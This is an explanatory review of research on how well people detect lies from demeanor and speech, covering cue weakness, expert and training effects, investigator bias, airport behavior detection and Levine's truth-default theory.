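Judges were more likely to disbelieve people who averted their eyes (r = .28), although averted gaze barely correlated with lying (r = .05). Still, 30 of the 66 cues in the analysis of verdicts correlated more strongly with disbelief than averted gaze did, including sounding uncertain, seeming ambivalent and telling an implausible story. The cues people say they look for are evidently a poor guide to what influences their judgments.

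Judges take in many cues at once, so Hartwig and Bond also needed a version of the model for cues in combination. It has three parts:

1. Use all the measured cues to predict statistically which senders are lying, and correlate the predictions with the truth. The result is the predictability of deception.
2. Use the same cues to predict which senders the judges will call liars, and correlate those predictions with the actual verdicts. This is the predictability of verdicts.
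3. Correlate the two sets of predictions with each other. A high correlation, or match, means that the judges respond to the cues in much the same way as the best formula for detecting lies would.

If the errors in the first two steps are unrelated, then

accuracy = predictability of deception × predictability of verdicts × match

Accuracy here is the correlation between verdicts and the truth, so guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 1. Hartwig and Bond took a typical value of .21 from Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis. The predictability of deception averaged .36 in 59 samples, and the predictability of verdicts .63 in 30 samples. They couldn't calculate the match from individual studies, so they worked it out from the other three numbers, as .21 ÷ (.36 × .63) = .93. That gives

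.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

If judges gave each cue the right weight and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23, so they have almost nothing to gain from learning which cues to use. If instead the cues fully determined their verdicts, with no inconsistency, accuracy would be .33. If instead the cues fully revealed who was lying, accuracy would be .59, even with judges as inconsistent as they are now. Hartwig and Bond therefore attribute low accuracy mostly to weak cues. They note that across 249 studies of other kinds of judgment, the available cues predicted the right answer with an average correlation of .80, more than twice the figure for lying.

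The match of .93 is the least certain number in the equation because it is calculated from the other three, which come from different sets of studies and have errors of their own. The formula also assumes that judges pick up nothing about lying beyond what the researchers measured. If they pick up the small amount usual in other fields, Hartwig and Bond calculate that the match would be between .73 and .86. Their conclusion still holds, because even if the match is only .73, making it perfect would raise accuracy only to about .27.

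Levine also objects that lens-model studies often treat cues as independent when they occur together. A judge may seem to be responding to a lack of detail when she is really responding to how unsure the speaker sounds. The three-factor version is less vulnerable to this problem because it analyzes the cues together, but the correlations for single cues can't show which cue a judge used.

Hartwig and Bond suggest that the cues are weak because people lie often enough to be good at it, and because liars and honest speakers are both trying to be believed, so both choose their words and watch how they come across. They add that lying is easy for most liars in the laboratory, because nobody challenges the details or has facts that could prove them wrong. The weakness of the cues would also explain why training people in them has raised accuracy by only a few points. Hartwig and Bond recommend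 changing how interviews are conducted instead of trying to improve the judge.

### Why some honest people look dishonest

Cues that differ little between truths and lies on average can still differ greatly between people. In experiments Levine and colleagues published in 2005, two people each told four truths and four lies, and the researchers measured eight cues in every message. Truths and lies differed on four of the cues, with d between 0.20 and 0.35, each time in the opposite direction from earlier research. The two people differed from each other on seven of the eight, with d as high as 2.72. Anyone who watched these recordings for suspicious mannerisms would mostly have noticed differences between the two speakers rather than between truths and lies.

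In Levine's account, observers react to a speaker's demeanor as a whole. Hesitation, a tense voice and an unfriendly face tend to occur together and create a single impression, which some people give most of the time. The lens model data suggest what this impression consists of. Judges were much less likely to disbelieve people who seemed competent (r = −.59), and they were also more likely to believe people who seemed cooperative, involved and pleasant. In the three studies that tested this, seeming competent had almost no correlation with telling the truth.

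Suppose, to use invented numbers, that judges believe an honest-looking person 80% of the time and a dishonest-looking person 30% of the time, whatever either says.

| | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-looking sender | 80% | 20% |
| Dishonest-looking sender | 30% | 70% |

If liars and truth-tellers are equally common, and half of each group looks honest, judges who go by demeanor are right exactly 50% of the time, though each will remember catching some shifty-looking liars. The judges still agree with one another about whom to believe, which is why speakers can differ so consistently in how believable they are while judges hardly differ in skill. It also means that judges keep misjudging the same people. An honest applicant who hesitates and avoids eye contact will be disbelieved in one interview after another, and a smooth liar will keep getting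 the benefit of the doubt.

Earlier exposure to a sender, which gives people a usual manner to compare against, improves accuracy slightly. But a person's manner also varies for reasons other than lying. In the 2005 recordings, four of the eight cues varied between messages from the same person even when all the messages were true or all were lies, with d between 0.41 and 0.84. Those differences are larger than any that separated truths from lies. A colleague who seems unlike himself today may be lying, but he may also be tired or find this topic harder to talk about than yesterday's.

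### Combining many cues

Combining weak cues predicts lies only a little better than using the strongest cue alone. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) collected 144 samples in which researchers had used between 2 and 255 cues to predict statistically which messages were lies. The predictions correlated .52 with the truth on average, compared with .43 for the strongest single cue in each study. Studies that used more cues were no more accurate.

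Both figures are too high, because the researchers tested each formula on the same messages they had used to fit it. If the liars in one sample happened to blink a lot, the formula would count blinking as a sign of lying. Hartwig and Bond estimated that on new messages the correlation would fall to .42, which corresponds to 67.9% correct, still well above the 54% that people manage. The new estimate also suggests that their earlier figure of .36 for the predictability of deception may have been somewhat low. Using .42 in the lens formula gives a match of about .79. Judges would then gain a little more from using the cues perfectly, but their accuracy would still reach only .26.

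Levine thinks that results like these don't carry over from one study to the next. A correlation of .43 is equivalent to a d of about 0.95. If some cue is usually that strong within a study, at least one cue should come close to that strength when researchers pool their results, but none does. His explanation is that the best cue keeps changing, and that a behavior that goes with lying in one set of recordings may go with honesty in another. Hartwig and Bond's correction allows for chance patterns in a limited sample, but it doesn't show that a formula built on students lying about a film will work on suspects lying about a burglary. Researchers could find out by fitting a formula in one study and testing it in another, which Levine says they seldom do. Until such tests are routine, 68% is an optimistic estimate for any new setting.

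Human judges are also handicapped because a formula of this kind requires many statements made in similar circumstances and prior knowledge of which were lies. An employer interviewing one applicant lacks both.

Defenders of leakage theory ask for tests with high stakes, and the same 144 samples include some. In 16 of them the senders were highly motivated, and most were lying to cover up a crime. The predictability of lies didn't differ significantly between these senders (.55), moderately motivated senders (.48) and senders with no special motivation (.54). Strong emotion made no significant difference either. Hartwig and Bond suggest that pressure affects honest suspects as much as guilty ones.

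This seems to conflict with DePaulo and colleagues' finding that cues were more pronounced when senders were motivated to succeed, especially when their identity rather than money was at stake. Both results could hold if motivation strengthens some individual cues without making the whole set more informative. Hartwig and Bond also had only 16 highly motivated samples, so they could have missed a modest benefit. They measured how well cues predicted lying but did not examine which cues were responsible, so serious lies might still produce different cues from trivial ones.

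Levine objects that supporters of leakage theory can explain away any failure by saying the stakes were too low, when the only evidence of low stakes is that the cues didn't appear. That explanation is hard to apply to criminal investigations, where the stakes are high. Suspects' lies were not noticeably easier to predict than students' lies, though they should have been if liars reliably failed to control their fear and guilt.

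### Beliefs about what liars say

Several of the better cues concern what people say, so knowing about them might help judges. In *I Told You So!* (January 2026), Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer asked 246 people whether liars show more, less or the same amount of each of 17 features of statements, such as coherence, contradictions and detail. The participants then judged four true and four false accounts of unpleasant personal experiences, presented as video, audio or transcript.

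On average, participants were right about 5.5 of the 17 features. Earlier research supports 10 of the 17 as signs of truth or deception, but the group as a whole recognized only two of those, that liars' stories are less coherent and that they contain more inconsistencies. Some of their beliefs were backwards. About 60% thought that liars correct themselves more often, although liars tend to leave out spontaneous corrections and other ordinary imperfections.

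People with more accurate beliefs rated true statements as slightly more credible (r = .136, less than 2% of the variation in ratings), but they rated lies no differently (r = .009). When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", accurate beliefs were no longer significantly linked to correct verdicts on truths (r = .119), and there was no link for lies. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that this is because most valid verbal cues indicate truth. A judge who knows these cues can recognize a statement that has them, but a statement without them might be a lie or a poor account of a real event.

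The study made it hard to detect any benefit from knowing the right cues. Participants correctly judged 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, or about 49% overall, and rated the lies as credible as the truths on a ten-point scale. Whether they watched, listened or read made no significant difference. If these statements contained few usable cues, knowing the right ones couldn't have helped much.

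Participants were most divided over the amount of detail. About 35% said liars give less, 37% said they give more, and 27% saw no difference. Yet in the studies behind the lens model, judges were clearly more likely to disbelieve a story with few details. Many people apparently respond to this cue without knowing it, and some do so while believing that liars give more detail.

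## Whether professional experience or training helps

Police officers, customs inspectors and court judges hear more lies than most people do, but experts were only slightly more accurate than other people in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis. It counted as experts anyone whose background researchers considered relevant, including detectives, psychiatrists, polygraph examiners, auditors, job interviewers and criminals. The 42 groups of experts were right 54.5% of the time and the 250 other groups 53.3%. The gap fell to half a percentage point after Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies, such as whether the people being judged had time to prepare.

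The fairest way to compare experts with laypeople is to have both judge the same messages. In nineteen studies that did this, the experts were no more accurate (d = −0.025, 95% CI −0.105 to 0.055). Even the upper end of that interval would mean an advantage of less than about one percentage point.

In a meta-analysis of 108 studies covering 16,537 people, professionals were about 55.5% accurate and laypeople 54.2%. Age, education and sex did not predict accuracy. In the 13 studies that recorded experience, people with more of it were, if anything, slightly less accurate (r = −.08). Confidence did not predict accuracy either, so a court has little reason to give extra weight to an officer who says he was certain that the suspect was lying.

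Detectives could fairly object that these tests leave out most of the evidence they use, such as testimony from a witness who contradicts the suspect. But the studies are still evidence against the narrower claim that years of dealing with liars teach people to detect lies from how someone looks and sounds.

### Why experience teaches so little

A customs inspector might watch 1,000 passengers, 50 of whom are smuggling something, and search the 100 who look most nervous. If nervousness is unrelated to smuggling, he will still catch about five smugglers, and these are the cases he will talk about at work. He will never learn that the other 45 or so were smuggling. He will learn that about 95 of the people he searched were innocent, but he can tell himself that they were nervous about something else.

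A detective's feedback may be even more misleading. If he wrongly decides that an innocent man is lying and presses him until he confesses, the confession seems to prove that the detective was right. In *Why Don't We Catch Liars?*, Ekman lists poor feedback among the reasons people fail to catch liars, along with the comfort of trusting others and an upbringing that teaches people to overlook lies. He agrees that most people cannot tell from demeanor whether someone is lying, but he maintains that most liars make detectable mistakes, which observers usually miss.

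Missing feedback does not appear to be the main problem, because telling people the right answers has helped only slightly. In four experiments, researchers told judges after each verdict whether it was correct. Accuracy rose by about 0.19 standard deviations, but excluding one unusually successful study reduced the gain to 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. The sessions were much shorter than a career, and the judges did not learn which cue should have guided them. Still, feedback can only teach people to use signs that exist, and the signs of lying are mostly weak.

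### The search for exceptional lie detectors

An average of 54% could still include a few people who do much better. The most famous evidence for such people comes from a test that Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan, a psychologist at the University of San Francisco, published in 1991. Science News' *Deception Detection* describes the test, in which about 500 people, including Secret Service agents, federal polygraphers and court judges, watched ten one-minute clips of nurses. Each nurse said she was enjoying a nature film, but half were watching gruesome medical footage, and Ekman and O'Sullivan had given them a professional reason to hide their distress.

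The Secret Service agents averaged 64%, while the other groups stayed much closer to chance. This is better evidence than an isolated high score usually is, because every group judged the same ten nurses, and an easy set of liars would have raised everyone's scores. The lies also suited Ekman's theory, since the nurses had to conceal a strong emotion while feeling it. Perhaps agents who spend their days scanning crowds for threats notice something that other people miss.

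In *A Few Can Catch a Liar* (1999), Ekman, O'Sullivan and Mark Frank tested a different kind of lie, asking professionals to judge whether people were lying or telling the truth about their opinions. Two law-enforcement groups and a group of clinical psychologists with a special interest in deception were highly accurate. The most accurate group, federal officers, scored 73%.

Both studies found their best groups by comparing several, however, and the top group in such a comparison probably owes part of its lead to luck. Each study also used a small set of senders, and an agent who is good at spotting hidden disgust in ten nurses may not be good at spotting a smuggler's or fraudster's lies. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who studies lie detection by police, told Science News that in his own early results nobody was consistently good or bad, and that "nobody is 80 percent overall."

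O'Sullivan then looked for gifted individuals, whom she called wizards. By 2004, she and her colleagues had tested more than 13,000 people and found 31 wizards, according to Payne in *TEST OF TRUTH If sleeping dogs lie, wizards will spot it*. The volunteers, who included lawyers, police officers and therapists, watched up to three sets of videos in which people talked about, for example, whether they had stolen $50.

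Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal objected in 2007 that chance could explain the wizards. Cash, Dianiska and Lane (2019), in *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, note that critics have also dismissed the high-scoring professional groups as a statistical fluke. In a simplified version of the search, suppose that 13,000 people with no special talent each judge ten clips, with a 54% chance of getting any one right. About 260 of them will get at least nine right. If those 260 take two more tests of ten clips each, about 44 will score eight or more on at least one of them, which is more than the number of wizards O'Sullivan found.

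If people must instead score eight or more on both of the later tests, only about two will pass by luck. The strength of O'Sullivan's evidence therefore depends on how she chose her wizards, and she and her critics disagreed about that. She replied that Bond and Uysal had misdescribed her procedure and ignored one class of experts.

In 2008 Charles Bond criticized the 1991 and 1999 studies as well. Ekman and O'Sullivan replied in *Scoring and reporting* that he had accused them of incompetence in one case and of suppressing data in the other. They said he had relied on a "tortured" reading of an unpublished manuscript and had cited it without their permission. The dispute doesn't settle whether wizards exist. To find out, researchers have to retest the high scorers on new material and count only the second result. Those who were lucky the first time should fall back to about 55 percent.

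For *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), Gary Bond (not Charles Bond) filmed paroled felons making true and false statements. He showed the recordings to students and law enforcement staff, then retested the best judges. Two correctional officers from the Bureau of Indian Affairs, both Native American women, scored above 80% in the first assessment and 90% in the second. Signal detection analysis showed that they distinguished true statements from false ones well and had no bias toward either answer. They decided quickly and relied on nonverbal behavior.

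This is the best evidence that exceptional lie detectors exist, and it comes from two people. It is consistent with the finding that judges in general hardly differ in skill, because a couple of gifted people would barely affect a correlation calculated over thousands. An employer or police chief who wants to find such a person can't rely on rank, experience or confidence. They would have to test many people on many statements already known to be true or false, then retest the best scorers.

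### Investigator bias

Training and experience may change people's judgments of sincerity without making them more accurate. Many American police officers learn the Reid technique, a commercial method of interviewing and interrogation that teaches them to read suspects' behavior. In an early experiment that Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe, participants committed one of four mock crimes and then denied involvement in a recorded interview. Observers trained in the Reid method of detecting deception were more confident than untrained observers but less accurate at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

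Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin later showed the interviews to experienced detectives. Each viewer saw eight male suspects, four guilty and four innocent, and knew only that between a quarter and three quarters of them were lying. The detectives were no more accurate than students, but they were more confident and more likely to accuse an innocent suspect.

In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) used signal detection theory to separate skill from suspicion in this and earlier research. Neither training nor experience improved people's ability to tell lies from truth, but both appeared to make them more inclined to answer "lie", which Meissner and Kassin named investigator bias. A suspicious detective catches more liars than a trusting student, which his colleagues may well mistake for skill, but he also disbelieves more truthful people.

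The evidence for the bias came from only four comparisons for experience and two for training. In Bond and DePaulo's much larger collection, experts believed 52% of messages and other people believed 56%. When both groups judged the same messages, the gap was under two percentage points and could have been due to chance. Bond and DePaulo also note that the experts, unlike the students, rarely judged people like themselves, which might make anyone warier. Investigator bias is therefore better established for police officers judging suspects than for professionals in general.

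Kassin and colleagues had students and police investigators watch or listen to prison inmates confessing to crimes, half of which the inmates had not committed. The students were generally more accurate, but the investigators were more confident and more inclined to believe that the confessors were guilty. The investigators seem to have presumed guilt, which leads an officer to doubt denials and accept confessions. Simple distrust can't explain their bias, because judging a speaker guilty meant believing the confession.

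In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues told participants beforehand that half the confessions were false. The investigators' bias toward guilt disappeared, so an instructor can apparently correct it just by stating the base rate. But the investigators were no better at telling which confessions were false, and no less confident in their judgments.

The bias matters because officers judge suspects before deciding whether to interrogate them. In the usual American sequence, officers first hold a fairly neutral interview to decide whether the suspect is probably guilty, then a confrontational interrogation if they think so. Detectives who had only the suspect's manner to go on in the first interview have probably interrogated quite a few innocent people, although some dismiss the danger of false confessions on the ground that they don't interrogate the innocent.

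### What training improves

Researchers have also tried teaching people signs of lying other than those in the Reid experiment, and two meta-analyses have pooled the results. The earlier one, from 2012, covered 16 published studies with 2,847 trainees and found that training raised accuracy by about half a standard deviation. The later one covered 30 studies with control groups, eight of them unpublished, and found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations. Critics attribute the higher figure partly to counting the same control groups several times. That can't fully explain it, because a supplementary analysis with one result per study gave 0.54. The choice of studies probably matters more. In the later meta-analysis, published studies showed a gain of 0.37 and unpublished ones 0.20.

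The kind of training made a considerable difference.

| What trainees received | Studies | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on their verdicts | 4 | 0.19 |
| Cues in visible behavior, voice or both | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of approaches | 9 | 0.34 |
| Cues in what people say | 7 | 0.65 |

In a typical training study, people judged only about 20 statements, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in their scores. Given that spread, training people to watch behavior and listen to the voice improves accuracy by roughly 3 percentage points, and teaching them what to look for in the words improves it by roughly 7. Someone who starts at 54% might reach 57% with the first kind of training or 61% with the second. Training in vocal cues alone had no measurable effect.

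Even the 3-point gain may overstate how much the courses in demeanor help. A few experimenters gave some participants bogus training or false feedback to test whether people do better merely from being told to pay attention. These groups gained 0.15 on average, though the figure could be due to chance and drops to 0.03 without one exceptional experiment. Most studies had no such group, so it is unclear how much of a small gain came from the cues and how much from the extra effort.

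A course can also seem to work by making people more suspicious. Bond and DePaulo's average judge correctly identifies 48% of lies and 61% of truths. If a course taught this judge nothing useful but made her suspicious enough to doubt half of all truth tellers, she would catch about 59% of lies, while her overall accuracy would stay between 54% and 55%. A company that advertised only the lies caught could claim an 11-point improvement.

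Only 11 of the 30 studies reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. In those studies, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations on average and barely changed accuracy on truths. If trainees had only become more willing to call statements lies, they would have become worse at recognizing truths, so some of the improvement must be real. But results varied widely, and in three of the 11 studies trainees became significantly worse at recognizing truths.

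The effect of training also depended on which signs the course taught. Courses on the signs of lying raised accuracy on lies by 0.55 but did not improve accuracy on truths. Courses on the signs of truth, such as plentiful detail, raised accuracy on truths by 0.78 and on lies by 0.25. Greater trust alone can't explain gains on both, although it may have contributed to the large gain on truths. Every course on the signs of truth dealt with what people say, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of verbal cues from the benefit of looking for honesty. Only four studies of these courses reported separate figures for truths and lies.

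Training courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect, while longer ones did. Written instructions worked, with or without a lecture or video, but a lecture or video alone did not. Practicing on examples made no difference, nor did having a trainer in the room. These comparisons are between different studies, which may have differed in other ways too, so they offer only tentative guidance for designing a course.

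Training courses are best tested against an untrained group, because people may improve on a second test only because they are used to the task or the second set of clips is easier. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these gains from learning. Two studies of a computer program called Agent99 Trainer used this kind of comparison and found improvements averaging 0.69 standard deviations. In six studies of various courses that also tested an untrained group twice, the average advantage of training was 0.18 standard deviations.

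Students were the judges in about 86% of the training studies and police or parole officers in about 10%, so it is uncertain whether experienced detectives, who may have habits to unlearn, would gain as much from a course in verbal content. Teaching interviewers when to reveal evidence is a different kind of training, because it changes what suspects do rather than how officers judge them.

### Demeanor in court

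American courts leave lie detection to jurors, who have neither experience nor training in it. Under the Eighth Circuit's 2002 model instructions for federal courts, which Bond and DePaulo quote, jurors are the "sole judges" of whether a witness is believable and should consider the witness's demeanor and "manner of testifying." Witnesses have to appear in person so that jurors can do this. The official view is that "lie detecting is what our juries do best," a phrase Bond and DePaulo take from the legal scholar Fisher.

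Replacing jurors with professionals wouldn't solve the problem, since court judges and police officers read demeanor no better. A stronger defense of the instructions is that demeanor is only one item on a list that usually includes a witness's memory, opportunity to see what happened, interest in the outcome and consistency with other evidence. Jurors also hear cross-examination and discuss the case with one another. A jury that relies mostly on these may reach a sound verdict even if its impressions of demeanor are worthless. But demeanor is the only item on the list that every juror can assess without effort, and the instructions include no warning about how little it reveals.

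Another disadvantage of trials is that witnesses have often told their story many times before testifying. In two experiments, Cash and colleagues had 241 students judge people who described or denied simple actions, such as bouncing a ball. The speakers had given some statements once and others three times. Repetition made both true and false descriptions more believable and harder to tell apart. It did not affect accuracy on short denials. The lies were trivial and lasted a few seconds, and three repetitions are hardly comparable to months of preparation with a lawyer. Still, the result suggests that a fluent witness may seem credible because of practice.

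### Behavior detection at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) relied on demeanor on a much larger scale. From 2007 it stationed behavior detection officers at airports across the country to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception. Officers questioned and searched people who showed enough of these signs, and could refer them to the police. The agency evidently knew the research, since the American Civil Liberties Union hosts a copy of Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis with TSA document numbers stamped on its pages.

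In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, published a study in which behavior detection officers picked out high-risk travelers more often than random selection did. The study counted travelers as "high-risk" for reasons such as carrying forged documents or being arrested, which are far more common than terrorism. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, judged the study too flawed to show that the program worked. In 2013 the GAO recommended that the TSA limit future funding for behavior detection. The TSA had spent about $900 million on it by then.

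A slightly useful cue fails when the people it is meant to find are extremely rare. Suppose one traveler in a million is planning an attack, and officers can tell attackers from other travelers as well as ordinary judges can tell lies from truths (a d′ of 0.24). If they stop the most suspicious 1% of travelers, they will stop about 10,000 innocent people per million and catch the attacker about 2% of the time. Such stops would be worthwhile only if real attackers were enormously more conspicuous than students lying in a laboratory. They might be more conspicuous, but nobody has shown a difference that large.

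In 2017, the GAO reviewed the TSA's shortened list of 36 suspicious behaviors and found no valid evidence for 28 of them. By then, the TSA was abolishing the separate job of behavior detection officer and moving those officers into the ordinary screening workforce.

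## Why people presume honesty

Most people hardly ever look for deceit, according to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine published in 2014. He argues that people passively accept what they hear as honest until something gives them a reason not to. This differs from the truth bias that experimenters measure. Judges in a laboratory know that some of the messages are lies and have to rule on each one, so they are making decisions even when they call most of the messages true. Someone chatting with a colleague makes no such decisions. If Levine is right, people believe a much larger share of what they hear in daily life than the 56% of messages they believe in experiments.

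In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine traces the idea that people presume honesty to an experiment he ran with Steve McCornack as a graduate student. They made some participants highly suspicious, and even those participants believed more often than they doubted. Levine at first attributed this to flawed or lazy thinking and blamed it for people's poor accuracy. He later came to think presuming honesty usually leads people to the right answer, and he changed "bias" to "default" in the name he had planned for the theory.

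### From belief to suspicion and back

Suppose an employer interviews an applicant who says she managed a team of ten. He believes her without considering whether he should. He needs what Levine calls a trigger to start doubting her, such as a motive to lie, a manner that seems dishonest, a story that contradicts itself, a conflict with something he already knows, or a warning from someone else. Then a former colleague of hers mentions that the team had four people. The employer becomes suspicious, which for Levine means that he suspends judgment, not that he disbelieves her. He goes back over what she said and calls her old firm.

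Levine assumes that it takes less to make people suspicious than to convince them that someone lied. For example, an employer might begin to doubt an employee's claim that she used to manage ten people. A staff list with four names might convince him that she lied. If her former firm explains that six contractors also reported to her, he will actively judge her honest. If he learns nothing either way, he may stay wary for a while, but Levine expects him to eventually believe her again. Suspicion can also begin long after the statement, perhaps in her second year in the job.

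Experiments support several of these steps. Levine and colleagues found that people almost always tell the truth when it serves their goals, and that listeners seem to know this. Listeners believed nearly all confessions of wrongdoing, which people rarely have a reason to fake, but were more doubtful of denials. Warnings from a third party also made people less trusting. But Levine reports that people are more likely to believe an answer if they have heard someone question the speaker, although they are no better at telling whether it is true.

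David Clare tested whether people believe others by default, without thinking about it. His participants heard true and false statements, some of them implausible, either face to face or on video. Some participants first judged whether the speaker was honest, while others first listed their thoughts. Of those who listed their thoughts before being asked about honesty, fewer than 5% mentioned honesty or deception. Clare and Levine later published this line of work as *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019). People may leave passing doubts off such a list, or be too polite to write them down. Participants who didn't think about deception also didn't necessarily believe what they heard, since someone half-listening to a stranger's story may neither consider whether it is a lie nor believe it.

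In a murder appeal, the defendant's lawyer cited Levine's 2014 paper on the theory (Targow, 2020, *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*). The judge had not let the defense make its opening statement until the prosecution had presented its case. Targow argued that jurors therefore had no reason to doubt a prosecution witness while she was testifying. An opening statement could serve as a trigger, but Levine also says that triggers can work long after a lie, so the jurors could still have reconsidered her testimony when they heard the defense's version. To argue that it was too late by then, Targow had to rely on separate research about how early jurors take sides.

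### Who lies and how others find out

Presuming honesty makes sense only if most of what people hear is honest. Kim Serota, Levine and Franklin Boster reported in 2010 that, in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, the most common number of lies people admitted to telling in the past 24 hours was zero, while a few people reported a great many. Researchers have since found the same pattern in Britain, the Netherlands and American high schools, and *What's New with Tim* (Levine, 2025) lists seven more studies from five continents.

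The average number of lies per person is misleading when a few people tell a large share of them. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 tell no lies in a day, 35 tell one each and 5 tell seven each. The average is 0.7 lies per person, but most people tell none, and five people tell half of the total. *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts* (Street, Bischof and colleagues, 2015) cites research with a roughly similar pattern, in which a very small minority told about half of all lies. These surveys rely on people to report their own lies honestly, so they may understate how much people lie. A survey of a single day also can't distinguish a habitual liar from someone who lied more than usual that day.

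People seldom discover a lie by watching the liar. In the 2002 study by Park, Levine and colleagues, 32% of the lies that students recalled were discovered through other people, 18% through physical evidence and 8% through unsolicited confessions. Others were discovered through some combination of methods. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) adds that the students caught only 14.9% of the lies as they heard them, and that about 40% took more than a week to discover.

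Memory may distort these figures, because a letter found in a drawer is more memorable than an odd look. So Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, asked students to fill in a survey each time they thought they had discovered a lie. Over ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies. Another five signed up but reported none, and four of them said they hadn't discovered any.

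The students discovered 41 of the 67 lies (61%) without having suspected anything beforehand. They did so mostly through evidence, a conflict with something they knew, or information from someone else. Only 10 of the 58 clues they mentioned were in the liar's behavior. When students were already suspicious, about a third of the strategies they described involved watching the speaker. But of the 19 strategies they rated most useful, only 4 involved watching the speaker, while 14 involved looking for information beyond the speaker's behavior.

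The students discovered 43% of the lies within ten minutes, far more than the 2002 study would suggest. One likely reason is that a survey filled in at the time records small lies that people soon forget. In both studies, however, the students decided what counted as a discovered lie. Someone who correctly senses a lie but never confirms it may not report it, which makes demeanor look less useful than it is. Students could also count a false accusation based on demeanor as a discovered lie, which would make demeanor look more useful than it is. Neither study includes lies that nobody discovered.

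### How the share of lies changes accuracy

The rule used earlier for the invented judge is Park and Levine's probability model, published in 2001. A verdict is correct if the judge believes a truth or doubts a lie, so overall accuracy equals accuracy on truths times the share of statements that are true, plus accuracy on lies times the share that are lies.

Bond and DePaulo's average judge is right about 61% of truths and 47% of lies. When half the messages are lies, her accuracy is

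(0.5 × 0.61) + (0.5 × 0.47) = 0.54

and when one in ten is a lie, it is

(0.9 × 0.61) + (0.1 × 0.47) = 0.596

or about 60%. Since the two shares always add up to one, the formula for this judge reduces to

accuracy = 0.61 − (0.14 × share of lies)

which is a straight line running from 61% when nobody lies to 47% when everybody does. The slope of 0.14 is the veracity effect. If she were equally accurate on truths and lies, the share of lies would make no difference.

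If judges couldn't tell lies from truths and believed 61% of all statements, they would catch 39% of lies, but they catch 47%. Levine suspects the difference comes from a few transparent liars, who nearly always give themselves away. To account for all of it, about 13% of lies would have to be obvious to everyone. The averages alone can't confirm his explanation, because they would be the same if many liars were each slightly easier to doubt than truth-tellers.

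The share of messages that are lies affects accusations much more than it affects accuracy. The table shows the results for the average judge hearing 10,000 messages.

| Share of lies | Lies caught | Truths wrongly doubted | All verdicts correct | "Liar" verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 2,350 | 1,950 | 54% | 55% |
| One in ten | 470 | 3,510 | 60% | 12% |
| One in a hundred | 47 | 3,861 | 61% | 1.2% |

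The last column is the number of lies caught divided by the number of accusations. When one message in ten is a lie, for example, the judge makes 3,980 accusations, and 470 of them are right.

Few people would call more than a third of their acquaintances liars, so suppose the judge is just as perceptive but more cautious, doubting only 5% of truths. On the bell-curve model described earlier, she would catch about 7.5% of lies. If one message in ten were a lie, about 14% of her accusations would be right. Her caution would spare thousands of honest people from accusation, but each accusation would be hardly more reliable than before.

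The formula is arithmetic, but experiments can test its assumption that judges' accuracy on truths and their accuracy on lies each stay the same when the mix changes. Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants, reported in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. In each experiment, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages (the average effect was r = .61), whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched. Earlier studies with recorded messages had found the same pattern.

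*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (Levine and Serota, 2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data, focusing on truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of using equal numbers of truths and lies. Averaging over an equal mix gives failures to spot lies as much weight as successes in recognizing truths. The average therefore understates how often people judge each other correctly in daily life, where truths are far more common. It probably overstates how often they catch liars, because people outside the laboratory haven't been told to expect lies.

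### Rival explanations of truth bias

Levine drew on the work of the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who takes a stronger position. Following the philosopher Spinoza, Gilbert argues that people can't understand a statement without at first believing it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. In a 1990 experiment, he and his colleagues taught people the supposed meanings of foreign words. After each one, they told people whether it was true or false, and sometimes interrupted them as they did so. When they had been interrupted, people tended to remember false meanings as true, but not true meanings as false.

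If Gilbert is right, distraction should make people more likely to believe a statement, and even people warned in advance should believe it at first. *ALIED* (Street, 2015) argues that the evidence goes against such a strict rule. Critics have pointed out that support for Gilbert comes from statements people know nothing about, such as the meaning of an unfamiliar word. When people have relevant knowledge, they can reject a false statement quickly and with little effort. In one study, suspicious judges who were distracted by another mental task called slightly more statements lies than undistracted judges did, rather than fewer as Gilbert's view predicts, though the difference could have been chance.

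These results are weaker evidence against Levine, who claims only that people usually don't consider the possibility of a lie. Street instead objects that truth-default theory has an open-ended list of triggers, so Levine's supporters can call anything that makes people disbelieve a statement a trigger. That is a fair criticism of the list, but other parts of the theory are easier to test. For example, Levine would have been wrong if most of Clare's participants had spontaneously written about whether the speaker was lying.

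Street proposes that truth bias is a sensible guess. In his account, called the adaptive lie detector, people prefer evidence about the particular statement, such as a photograph of Mark beside the Eiffel Tower when he says he has never been to France. When such evidence is weak or missing, they rely on what they know about the situation, including how often people lie in it. Since most people are honest most of the time, they usually guess that the statement is true. If Street is right, people should guess "lie" just as easily in situations where they expect lies.

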